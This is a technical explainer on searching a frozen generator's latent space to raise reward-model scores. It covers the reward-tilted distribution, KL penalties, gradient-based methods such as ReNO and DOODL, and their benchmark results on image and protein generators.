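# Reward-guided search in a generator's latent space as an alternative to fine-tuning

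## Generators, latents and rewards

A generative model turns random numbers into new data that resemble its training data, such as images, text or protein structures. The outputs often fall short of what people want, and the usual remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the model through further training. Reward-guided search in latent space leaves the model unchanged and looks for random numbers that produce better outputs. It relies on the observation, which motivates *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), that the same text-to-image model, with the same prompt, can produce a good image from one set of random numbers and a poor one from another.

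The generator is a trained function f that turns a random input z, called the latent, into an output x = f(z). The generator is frozen, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusted) don't change. The prompt, if there is one, is also fixed, so only z varies. In most models, z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

### Where the randomness enters

Treating a generator as a fixed function of Gaussian noise loses almost no generality. In *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling*, Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) rely on the noise outsourcing lemma. If a model has Gaussian hidden variables and some further randomness, then some deterministic function f of a larger Gaussian vector z reproduces it. The lemma does not specify which f to use, and many would work, but each common family of models has an obvious choice.

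A generative adversarial network (GAN) is the simplest case. Its generator maps a fairly short Gaussian vector directly to an image. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. It is not used afterwards.

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), a decoder network takes a Gaussian code w and computes a mean μ(w) and a spread σ(w). The output is x = μ(w) + σ(w)ξ, where ξ is a second Gaussian draw of the same size as the data, so the latent is w and ξ together. A search can often skip much of this latent. For example, NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE for faces, has 36 groups of latents, but Venkatraman and colleagues worked on only the first four, which account for nearly all the variation in facial features.

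A normalizing flow is an invertible function, so its latent needs exactly as many numbers as its output. The continuous version carries a point from noise to data along a learned velocity field, dx_t = v(x_t, t) dt, and the latent is the starting point. Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model, belongs to this family despite its name. It generates a compressed image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. (Engineers call the compressed image a latent as well. It is not the same thing as z, the random input.)

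The generators that Venkatraman and colleagues used in their experiments give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Generator | Family | Numbers in the latent | Numbers in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN-GAN, small images | GAN | 128 | 3,072 |
| StyleGAN3, faces | GAN | 512 | 196,608 |
| NVAE, faces | VAE | 5,120 (first four groups) | 196,608 |
| I-CFM, small images | Flow | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Flow on compressed images | 65,536 | 786,432 |
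| FoldFlow 2, proteins of 64 residues | Flow | 448 | 448 |

FoldFlow 2 differs slightly from the Gaussian pattern because it uses a rotation and a shift for each protein residue instead of a plain vector.

For a diffusion model, what counts as the latent depends on the sampler. Training shows a network mixtures of a clean image and Gaussian noise, x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε, and the network learns to estimate the noise ε. Sampling starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, typically around fifty. The original procedure, DDPM (for denoising diffusion probabilistic model), injects fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same training also supports a sampler that injects none, now known as DDIM. *MAGiDiff* (2026), a paper on images of the Sun, gives its update rule:

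x_s = √ᾱ_s x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) ε̂

Here ε̂ is the network's current estimate of the noise, x̂_0 is the clean image implied by that estimate, and s is a lower noise level than the current one. Sampling is deterministic once the initial latent is chosen, so that latent alone determines the image. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) identifies this as a key advantage of the method. Song and colleagues mainly wanted faster sampling, and they generated samples 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM. They also found that interpolating between two latents gives meaningful intermediate images, which is encouraging for attempts to improve a latent by small changes.

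With the stochastic sampler, f is still a function, but its latent consists of the starting noise and the noise used at each of the T steps, making it T + 1 times as large as the starting noise alone. For a compressed image of 65,536 numbers and fifty steps, the latent has about 3.3 million numbers.

Long chains of steps are slow and make f hard to differentiate, because gradients tend to explode or vanish when propagated back through them. One-step generators such as SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and HyperSDXL avoid these problems. They are distilled from slower models and turn noise into an image in a single evaluation. Eyring and colleagues built ReNO on such models. HyperSDXL's distillation already included some reward fine-tuning, so any gain from latent search on that model comes on top of fine-tuning.

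### Rewards and what they stand for

A reward is a function that takes an output, usually with its prompt, and returns a number. Most rewards for images are models trained to approximate human judgement. Several build on CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into one vector space where a picture lies close to its caption.

- CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it as 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c and v are CLIP's vectors for the text and the image.
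- The LAION aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a linear function of CLIP's image vector, fitted to people's ratings from 1 to 10 of how much they liked an image.
- ImageReward comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, who trained BLIP, another image-and-text network, on 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
- HPSv2 is a version of CLIP that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, fine-tuned on their collection of 798,090 human choices between images.
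- PickScore is also a fine-tuned CLIP. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained it on more than half a million choices by users of a web app, who were judging images for prompts they had written themselves.

ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are all trained on pairs of images for the same prompt. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) set out the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in their survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models*. Under this model, people prefer image a to image b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the choices people actually made. The fit depends only on differences in reward, so a score of 1.2 means little without the scores of other images for the same prompt.

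On held-out choices from the web app, Kirstain and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.5% for PickScore, 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for the aesthetic predictor, which is the same as guessing under a scoring rule that gives half marks for some ties. Human experts reached 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the user had in mind. On the test set of Xu and colleagues, ImageReward reached 65.1%, which is about the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. PickScore and ImageReward each did best on data from their own makers, which suggests that each has learned some habits of its annotators as well as preferences that people share.

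Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing version 2.0 with version 1.4. A latent search compares outputs of one generator for one prompt, so many of its comparisons will be close ones on which even people disagree. A search that optimises the reward heavily can over-optimise it, so that the reward keeps rising while quality stagnates or falls.

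In protein design, rewards may come from physics simulations rather than human taste. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* that many of these are not differentiable. Methods that need the gradient of the reward cannot use those simulations.

Raising a reward also moves the outputs away from what the generator would ordinarily produce, and the usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution p and the original distribution q,

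D_KL(p ‖ q) = E_{x∼p}[log p(x) − log q(x)].

The KL divergence of p from q is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of the logarithm of each output's probability under p divided by its probability under q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes it. If a procedure keeps a random tenth of what a generator can produce, in the original proportions, and never produces the rest, its divergence from the generator is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Many methods maximise the average reward minus α times this divergence. The optimal distribution is the reward-tilted distribution, which reweights each output's original probability in proportion to exp(reward / α).

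### Ways to raise a reward

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights so that ordinary samples score higher. The training takes a lot of compute, but generating each output afterwards takes no more than before. Xu and colleagues considered it too wasteful to generate many images and filter them, so they devised a fine-tuning method to go with ImageReward. Eyring and colleagues object that fine-tuning is especially prone to reward hacking, another name for over-optimisation, and that some fine-tuning work used fewer than fifty prompts, so its gains may not carry over to new ones.

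Best-of-n selection draws n ordinary outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradients or training. Kirstain and colleagues tried a version that used PickScore and varied both the noise and some stock phrases in the prompt. In human ratings, the selected images had a 71.4% win rate against the model's plain output.

Latent search starts from a sampled latent and changes it, either by following the reward's gradient back through f or by trial and error. The search is repeated for each output. A latent sampler is a second model, trained once, that produces latents whose outputs score well. Both methods work on latents rather than pixels because a change to the latent has to pass through the generator, which tends to turn it into a visible change. Changes made directly to pixels can satisfy a classifier without visibly altering the image, as Wallace, Gokul and colleagues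 (2023) note in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, citing adversarial attacks on image classifiers.

Guidance, finally, leaves the starting noise alone and pushes the intermediate states of sampling. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, write the gradient-based form for a flow model as an ordinary step plus a correction:

x_{t′} = x_t + (t′ − t) v(x_t, t) + λ_t ∇r(x̂_0)

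The gradient is taken with respect to x_t, and λ_t sets the guidance strength. Reward models are meant for finished images, but during sampling only the estimate x̂_0 is available. Using the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", Wallace and colleagues show that at high noise levels a single-step estimate is a poor guide to the image that fifty steps produce. Latent search avoids this error by scoring the finished output, but it has to run the whole generator for every evaluation.

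The line between latent search and guidance blurs once the noise of every step counts as latent. A stochastic sampling step has the form

x_next = x + v(x, t) Δt + σ√Δt ξ,

with ξ the fresh noise. Adding δ to ξ shifts the next state by σ√Δt δ, and a guidance correction of that size would have done exactly the same. NoiseTilt, one of the methods that Jeon and Kim compare with their own, works this way: it feeds the reward's gradient in through the noise term. Even the line with fine-tuning gives way here. Venkatraman and colleagues prove that training a sampler to choose all the step noises in order, given the current state, amounts to relative trajectory balance, an existing method for fine-tuning diffusion models. The distinctions are clean only where all the randomness enters at the start, as it does in GANs, flows and DDIM.

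### From GANs to diffusion models

Searching a generator's inputs for a high score is older than modern diffusion models. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) built on an earlier method by the same group, which used gradient ascent on a generator's input code to find images that strongly activated a chosen neuron in a separate classifier. The images looked realistic but hardly varied. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different random starts led to nearly the same close-up against a green background. The new method treated the search as approximate sampling. One term pulled the code towards typical codes, another raised the probability of the class, and a little noise kept the search moving. This produced varied images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The codes were activations from inside a classifier, so they were latents only in a loose sense.

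In *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020) sampled from a GAN's Gaussian latent space, using the GAN's own discriminator as the reward. Let d(x) be the discriminator's log-odds that x is real. They proved that if latents follow a density proportional to p(z) exp(d(f(z))), the outputs follow the generator's distribution reweighted by exp(d(x)), and that with a perfect discriminator this is the distribution of the real data. The proof assumes that the generator can produce everything in the data, because reweighting cannot add a kind of image that the GAN never makes. They sampled latents with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits latents in proportion to their density. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised an existing GAN's Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, from 8.22 to 9.09 with no further training.

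In 2023 Wallace and colleagues introduced DOODL, to their knowledge the first method to optimise a diffusion model's latents directly. On two sets of deliberately odd prompts, it beat guidance by 3.1% and 2.6% in CLIP score. As a precaution, they optimised against one CLIP model and measured with another, although the two models' training data overlapped. DOODL took about ten minutes per image. In 2024 Eyring and colleagues cut the time to between 20 and 50 seconds by using one-step generators. Venkatraman and colleagues introduced a latent sampler in 2025 that needs no gradient from the reward or the generator. This let them apply it to FoldFlow 2 with a non-differentiable reward for proteins of more varied structure.

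## The reward-tilted distribution and its counterpart in latent space

Fine-tuning, latent search and latent samplers change different things, but many of these methods aim at the same distribution of outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the simplest target, the highest possible average reward, is a bad one for language models. Their argument holds for any generator. Average reward is highest when the generator produces only the best-scoring output, or only outputs that tie for best. Even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not fix this, because few people would want an image model that answers a prompt with the same picture every time.

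### Deriving the target

The usual remedy is the KL penalty introduced earlier. With p for the distribution of the generator's ordinary outputs and p′ for any other distribution, the objective is

J(p′) = E_{x∼p′}[r(x)] − α D_KL(p′ ‖ p),

where α > 0 is the price of one nat, in units of reward. Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one average gives

J(p′) = α E_{x∼p′}[log( p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / p′(x) )].

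The numerator is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = E_{x∼p}[exp(r(x)/α)], makes it one:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z.

Putting Z p*(x) back in place of the numerator leaves

J(p′) = α log Z − α D_KL(p′ ‖ p*).

The first term does not depend on p′. The second is zero when p′ equals p* and negative otherwise, so p*, the reward-tilted distribution, is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model agents. The derivation requires Z to be finite, as *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. This always holds for a reward with an upper limit, such as CLIP score, which never exceeds 2.5.

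Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with p as the prior, exp(r(x)/α) as the evidence and p* as the posterior. For some rewards, p* is literally a posterior. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) considers rewards computed from a feature vector, such as CLIP's vector for an image. If this vector is observed only through Gaussian noise, the posterior over images is p tilted by a reward with a linear and a quadratic term in the features. If all the vectors have length 1, the quadratic term is constant, leaving only the linear one to affect the tilt. The LAION aesthetic predictor is linear in CLIP's vector, so in that case tilting by it amounts to conditioning on a noisy measurement of the vector.

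For any two outputs a and b, the formula gives

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / α).

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the tilted distribution, so it doesn't matter that comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant. Doubling every reward, however, has the same effect as halving α. Whether α = 1 is a natural balance between reward and closeness to the generator, as *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik et al., 2025) describes it, therefore depends on the units of the reward. It has a clear meaning for a reward on the Bradley–Terry scale, where the odds that people prefer a to b are exp(r(a) − r(b)). Tilting at α = 1 then multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by those odds.

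Researchers often tilt much harder than that. Venkatraman and colleagues set 1/α to 30 when they trained a latent sampler for Stable Diffusion 3 with ImageReward. At that setting, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies an image's probability relative to another's by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. The target is still formally a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the original model, but the penalty for departing from that model then holds back only outputs that it very rarely produces.

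### Three outputs

Suppose a generator has only three possible outputs: A with probability 0.90, B with 0.09 and C with 0.01. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At α = 1, the reweighted values are 0.90 × e⁰ = 0.900, 0.09 × e¹ = 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.201. They add up to Z = 1.346, and dividing each by Z gives the shares in the second row of this table.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from the generator, nats |
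|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator unchanged | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0 |
| Tilted, α = 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Tilted, α = 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.28 | 2.84 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | 4.61 |

At α = 1, the objective J is 0.12 for the unchanged generator and 3 − 4.61 = −1.61 for a generator that always produces C. The tilted distribution has a higher J than either, at log 1.346 = 0.30. Halving α raises C's share from 15% to 72%, because the tilt then multiplies C's probability relative to A's by e⁶ ≈ 403 instead of e³ ≈ 20. B's reward is between those of A and C, and its share first rises and then falls as the tilt gets stronger.

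### The same target in latent space

To produce p*, one could change the generator. One could also leave it frozen and change the distribution of its latents. An ordinary latent has the Gaussian density N(z; 0, I). Define a tilted version of it by scoring each latent with the reward of the output it leads to:

q*(z) = N(z; 0, I) exp(r(f(z))/α) / Z.

If z follows q*, then f(z) follows p* exactly. Che and colleagues' result for GANs is the special case in which the discriminator supplies the reward. To prove the general statement, take any function h of the output and work out its average:

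E_{z∼q*}[h(f(z))] = (1/Z) E_{z∼N(0,I)}[h(f(z)) exp(r(f(z))/α)]
= (1/Z) E_{x∼p}[h(x) exp(r(x)/α)]
= E_{x∼p*}[h(x)].

The first and third lines follow from the definitions of q* and p*. The second holds because p is defined as the distribution of f(z) for Gaussian z. If h is 1 on some set of outputs and 0 elsewhere, the result shows that f(z), with z drawn from q*, falls in that set with the same probability as a draw from p*. If h is 1 everywhere, it shows that Z is the same constant in both spaces.

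The proof does not require f to be invertible, or even continuous. Venkatraman and colleagues prove a more general version and point out that the proof avoids computing the density of the outputs, which normally requires an invertible and smooth f. Their version also allows any non-negative weight in place of exp(r/α), so a weight of 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for the rest restricts the distribution to acceptable outputs.

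The three-output generator is a good test of the identity because its f is neither invertible nor continuous. Let z be a single Gaussian number, and let f return A when z is below 1.28, B when z is between 1.28 and 2.33, and C above that. These cut-offs give the right probabilities. At α = 1, q* is the Gaussian density multiplied by 0.74 where f returns A, 2.02 where it returns B and 14.9 where it returns C. Drawing z from q* produces A, B and C in the proportions 67, 18 and 15. The identity holds even though the gradient of the reward with respect to z is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search would fail.

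The proof requires z to determine the output completely. With a stochastic sampler, changing the starting noise alone is generally not enough. In the extreme case, the later noise determines the output and the starting noise has no effect. Eyring and colleagues connect their result to a theory of fine-tuning for stochastic diffusion models. In that theory, the optimal distribution weights each starting noise by the average of exp(r/α) over the outputs it could lead to, and the later steps also need steering. For a deterministic generator, that average has only one term and the later steps need no correction, which leaves q*.

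### A Gaussian example

A second example has no flat stretches and allows exact answers in any number of dimensions. The generator is the identity, f(z) = z, with a Gaussian latent of d numbers. The reward is the component of z along one fixed direction, r(z) = u·z, where u has length 1. Completing the square in the exponent of q* gives

−‖z‖²/2 + u·z/α = −‖z − u/α‖²/2 + 1/(2α²).

The tilted distribution is therefore a Gaussian with the same spread and its mean at u/α. The mean shifts by 1/α along the rewarded direction and stays the same in every other direction, so the average reward rises from 0 to 1/α. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of unit variance is half the squared distance between their means, so the tilted distribution diverges from the original by 1/(2α²) nats. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 raises the average reward from 1 to 10 and the divergence from 0.5 to 50 nats.

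Without the penalty, the problem has no finite answer, because moving further along u always raises the reward. With it, the average reward equals √(2 D_KL), so ten times the reward requires a hundred times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention a similar pattern for which they had no explanation: other researchers had found that when language models are fine-tuned on human feedback, the average reward is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The Gaussian example reproduces this pattern exactly, but that is only a hint at an explanation, since real rewards are not linear functions of Gaussian numbers.

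### Sampling and maximising

A latent sampler tries to draw from q*, while a latent search looks for one good z. Eyring and colleagues write the search as maximising r(f(z)) minus a penalty that keeps z plausible. If the penalty is α‖z‖²/2, this objective equals α log q*(z) up to a constant. The search then finds the point where the density q* is highest, which can be quite unlike a sample from q*.

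In the Gaussian example, the peak of q* is at u/α, which has length 1/α, while draws from q* have a squared length of about d + 1/α². Stable Diffusion 3 has d = 65,536 latent dimensions, so with α = 0.1 the peak has length 10 and the draws have length about 256. The reward is 10 at the peak and averages 10 over the draws, so comparing rewards does not reveal this difference.

The three-output generator shows a second discrepancy. With α = 1, the best latent for A is z = 0, which scores 0. The best for B is at the cut-off z = 1.28 and scores 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, and the best for C is at z = 2.33 and scores 3 − 2.71 = 0.29. A perfect search therefore always returns C, although C makes up only 15% of the tilted distribution.

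The latent space can be rearranged so that A occupies the middle 90% (z between −1.64 and 1.64), B the next stretch on either side, and C everything beyond ±2.58. The probabilities, rewards and p* stay the same, but the best scores become 0 for A, −0.35 for B and −0.32 for C, so the search always returns A. The noise outsourcing lemma leaves the choice of f open, and the result of the search depends on that choice, whereas a correct sampler draws from p* whichever f is used.

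Searching may still suit someone who needs only one good picture. Korbak and colleagues concede that people may care only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but they argue that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor.

Sampling exactly from q* is possible in principle when the reward has a known maximum r_max. One draws an ordinary latent, accepts it with probability exp((r(f(z)) − r_max)/α), and otherwise tries again. In the three-output example, this takes about 15 draws per accepted sample at α = 1 and 72 at α = 0.5. At 1/α = 30, an output whose reward is one point below the maximum is accepted about once in ten trillion tries, which is why researchers train samplers to approximate q* instead.

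Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of a target from the method used to reach it, because either can fail without the other. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't match what people want, or the method may fail to reach a good target. In the example, a collapse onto C at α = 1 would be a failure of the method, because the target there is a mixture.

### The data-processing inequality

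Keeping the outputs close to the generator's own is hard to enforce directly, because it involves comparing probabilities of outputs. For distilled generators, as Eyring and colleagues explain, computing those probabilities is usually infeasible. The latents start from a plain Gaussian, so measuring how far they have moved is often much easier. The data-processing inequality makes the easier measurement useful. If q is any distribution of latents and p_q is the distribution of outputs it produces, then

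D_KL(p_q ‖ p) ≤ D_KL(q ‖ N(0, I)).

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a set of lecture notes, derives the inequality from a chain rule for divergences. For a deterministic generator, the chain rule reads

D_KL(q ‖ N) = D_KL(p_q ‖ p) + E_{x∼p_q}[ D_KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(z | x) ) ].

The last term compares, for each output x, how q and the Gaussian divide their probability among the latents that produce x. It cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. It is zero when f is one-to-one, since each output then has only one latent. But if f ignores one of its latent numbers, shifting that number by 3 adds 4.5 nats to the KL divergence in latent space without changing any output.

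The last term is also zero for q*, whatever f is. Two latents with the same output have the same reward, so tilting multiplies their densities by the same factor and preserves their proportions. The divergences in latent space and output space are therefore equal at the optimum. In the three-output example, both are 0.33 nats at α = 1. This also makes q* the closest to the Gaussian of all the latent distributions that produce p*. Eyring and colleagues give a longer proof of this using Lagrange multipliers.

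Methods that learn a distribution over latents can therefore penalise the latent divergence, which is at least as large as the output divergence. Sometimes the latent divergence is also hard to compute. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts latents by random Gaussian corrections. The adjusted latents have no readily computable density, but the corrections do, and by a second use of the inequality, the divergence of the corrections is an upper bound on the latent divergence.

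A limit on the divergence also limits how common a rare type of output can become. The lecture notes show this by applying the inequality to a yes-or-no question about the output. Suppose the generator produces a certain kind of garbled image once in a million draws. If the latent distribution stays within 2.3 nats of the Gaussian, garbled images can make up at most about 20% of the new outputs. That is the worst case, in which nearly all of the permitted change goes into garbling, but it shows that a couple of nats can allow more garbled images than one might expect. The bound gives no limit for a search that returns one fixed latent, because a single point is infinitely far from a Gaussian in KL divergence.

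### What tilting cannot add

Tilting multiplies probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Shin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their latent sampler and note that every method with the target p* shares it. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same limitation if it reaches that target.

Very rare outputs are nearly as hard to obtain as impossible ones. If an output has a probability of one in a billion and a reward 3 points above all the others, tilting at α = 1 raises its probability to only about 20 in a billion. Raising it to one half would require an α of about 0.145. At such settings, a sampler also has to find the output before it can learn to favour it.

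The limit is a safeguard when the reward is unreliable outside the generator's range. A reward model may give a high score to a meaningless pattern of pixels, but the search can't return that pattern if the generator can't produce it. The amount of protection depends on the generator. StyleGAN3 has only 512 latent numbers, so its outputs occupy a very thin slice of the space of possible images. A flow, whose latent is as large as its output, can in principle reach almost any output from some latent, however improbable. The identity generator in the Gaussian example can produce every vector, so α is the only restraint.

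The limit also doesn't help with flaws that the generator already has. Suppose that output C is a garbled image that the reward model overrates. Tilting at α = 0.5 raises its share of the generator's outputs from 1% to 72%. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the target distribution itself is wrong, so a more accurate sampler would only match it more closely.

The limit is a problem when the desired output is outside the generator's range. No latent will make a face generator draw a bridge, for instance. That would require a different generator, or further training on data that contain the missing kind of output. But search can help when the desired outputs are only uncommon. Protein generators, for example, produce too few structures rich in β-sheets (flat, pleated arrangements of the chain), so Shin and colleagues chose a reward that makes them more frequent.

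They leave the search for good outputs outside the generator's range to future research. They also expect latent methods to become more attractive as larger and more varied training sets bring more high-reward outputs within reach. This seems likely, but a wider range can also include more outputs that a flawed reward overrates, so restricting the search to that range may protect less against the reward's errors.

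## Optimising a single latent

A latent search has to work out which change to z will raise the reward. If the reward and the generator are both differentiable, a gradient supplies the answer, and the search is a simple loop:

1. Draw a latent z from the Gaussian.
2. Generate x = f(z) and compute its reward r(x).
3. Compute the gradient of the reward with respect to x, and send it back through the generator to z.
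4. Move z a little way along the resulting gradient and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds the user keeps the last output, or the best one so far. Step 3 is the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian of f at z, the matrix of rates at which each number in the output changes with each number in the latent. Then

∇_z r(f(z)) = Jᵀ ∇_x r(x).

For Stable Diffusion 3, J would have about 50 billion entries. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training neural networks, computes the product without constructing J.

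A step of size η adds ηJᵀ∇_x r(x) to the latent, and to first order the output changes by

Δx = η J Jᵀ ∇_x r(x).

*D-Flow* (Ben-Hamu, Puny et al., 2024) uses this formula to explain why searching through a generator tends to give realistic outputs. In the linear case, f(z) = Jz, JJᵀ is exactly the covariance matrix of the generator's ordinary outputs. Suppose the output consists of x₁ = 3z₁ and x₂ = 0.1z₂, and the reward rises equally fast in both. Gradient ascent on the output itself would change both equally, but gradient ascent on the latent changes x₁ 900 times as much as x₂, because the variance of x₁ among ordinary outputs is 900 times as large.

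For diffusion and flow models with a perfectly trained network, Ben-Hamu and colleagues show that J is built up from similar covariances, one for each moment of sampling. Each describes how the clean data could still vary given the current noisy state. In one demonstration, they started from a generated picture of a bulbul, a kind of bird, and used the search to match 90% of the pixels of a different picture. The intermediate images still looked like birds and passed through several species of bulbul. However, the analysis covers only one small search step, and many such steps can still move a latent far from where it began.

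### Long sampling chains

With a fifty-step sampler, the gradient has to pass back through fifty uses of a large network. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, which Wallace and colleagues say would take nearly a terabyte of memory. The usual remedy, gradient checkpointing, discards most of these results and recomputes them during the backward pass, which saves memory but takes longer. Their method, DOODL, instead uses an invertible sampler. It keeps two copies of the image and updates each from the other in a way that can be undone exactly, so the backward pass can reconstruct earlier states from later ones.

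Gradients can explode or vanish because backpropagation multiplies them by fifty Jacobians, one per step. If each Jacobian stretched the gradient by 10%, it would grow about 117-fold, and if each shrank it by 10%, only about half a percent would remain. Wallace and colleagues needed a weight of just 0.1 on their CLIP loss, compared with 30 for ordinary guidance, which they attributed partly to gradients growing through repeated calls to the network. They also capped every component of the gradient, added a little random noise at each update and restored the latent to its original length.

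DOODL's optimisation helped most on tasks where guidance barely works, such as putting a particular dog, known only from a photograph, into a new scene. Most raters accepted the result in 14% of cases for DOODL and 1% for guidance. DOODL had almost no advantage over guidance in general visual appeal (48% wins to 45%), and it was more likely to warp the content.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues shortened the chain by using a solver with only six network evaluations. They combined checkpointing with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients. Their losses mostly measured fit to data, in tasks such as filling in missing parts of images or audio, or generating molecules with a chosen property. A search still took 5 to 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 with large text-to-image or text-to-audio models.

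In the ReNO paper, Eyring and colleagues give times of 40 minutes for D-Flow and about 10 for DOODL, but when they tested DOODL themselves on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it took 20 minutes per image, or 24 seconds per update.

### ReNO

ReNO (for reward-based noise optimisation) uses one-step generators, so the gradient passes through the generator's network only once. Each round computes

g_t = clip(∇_z [Σ λ_i r_i(f(z_t)) + penalty])
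v_t = 0.9 v_{t−1} + η g_t
z_{t+1} = z_t + v_t.

The sum combines several rewards with weights λ_i, and the penalty discourages latents of unusual length. The clipping shortens any gradient longer than 0.1, and v_t is a running total that carries part of each move into the next. After 50 rounds, the method returns the image from the search with the highest total reward. Eyring and colleagues don't look for the true maximum, because they expect it to be an image that exploits the reward models.

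ReNO optimises a weighted sum of CLIP score, HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore. Their scales differ widely, with PickScore usually between 20 and 30 and HPSv2 between 0.2 and 0.4. The weights compensate for this but still favour ImageReward, which can change the sum by four points over its usual range, compared with one point for CLIP score or HPSv2 and half a point for PickScore. ReNO also tests each reward separately on SD-Turbo, measuring how well colours, shapes and textures match the prompt, and reports the LAION aesthetic score, which the search does not optimise.

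| Reward optimised | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 5.65 |
| CLIP score | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 5.48 |
| HPSv2 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 5.75 |
| PickScore | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 5.71 |
| ImageReward | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 5.61 |
| All four | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 5.70 |

ImageReward alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement in following the prompt. It slightly lowers the aesthetic score, but adding the other rewards reverses that. In another test, each reward was left out of the search in turn, and its score still rose for 80% to 95% of SD-Turbo images, depending on the reward. This is decent evidence that the search improves something the rewards have in common, although HPSv2, PickScore and the CLIP model all use the same network architecture and could share some of its mistakes.

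The main results come from two benchmarks of prompts that combine objects and attributes, such as "a yellow reindeer and a blue elephant". T2I-CompBench has 6,000 prompts in six categories. GenEval has 552 and uses an object detector to check the images.

| Generator | T2I-CompBench colour, plain | with ReNO | GenEval mean, plain | with ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
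| SD-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

FLUX-schnell normally takes four steps. Eyring and colleagues optimised its latent using one step, then used the improved latent in the four-step version, so a latent that is good for a fast sampler can also be good for a slower one.

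The gains on GenEval are more convincing than those on T2I-CompBench. T2I-CompBench scores colours, shapes and textures by asking a version of BLIP questions about the image. ImageReward, the main reward, is also built on BLIP, so the benchmark and the reward may make the same errors. GenEval uses an object detector, which has less in common with the four rewards.

The gains on GenEval are uneven. For SD-Turbo, the score for showing two requested objects rose from 0.51 to 0.82, and the score for counting rose from 0.38 to 0.60. The score for placing objects correctly relative to each other rose only from 0.07 to 0.12, while DALL-E 3, a larger commercial model, scored 0.43. A search can only find arrangements that the generator can produce and the reward models can detect. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models limit the placement score, because generators of different sizes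 and designs ended up with similar scores, and reward models of this kind are known to score relations between objects inaccurately.

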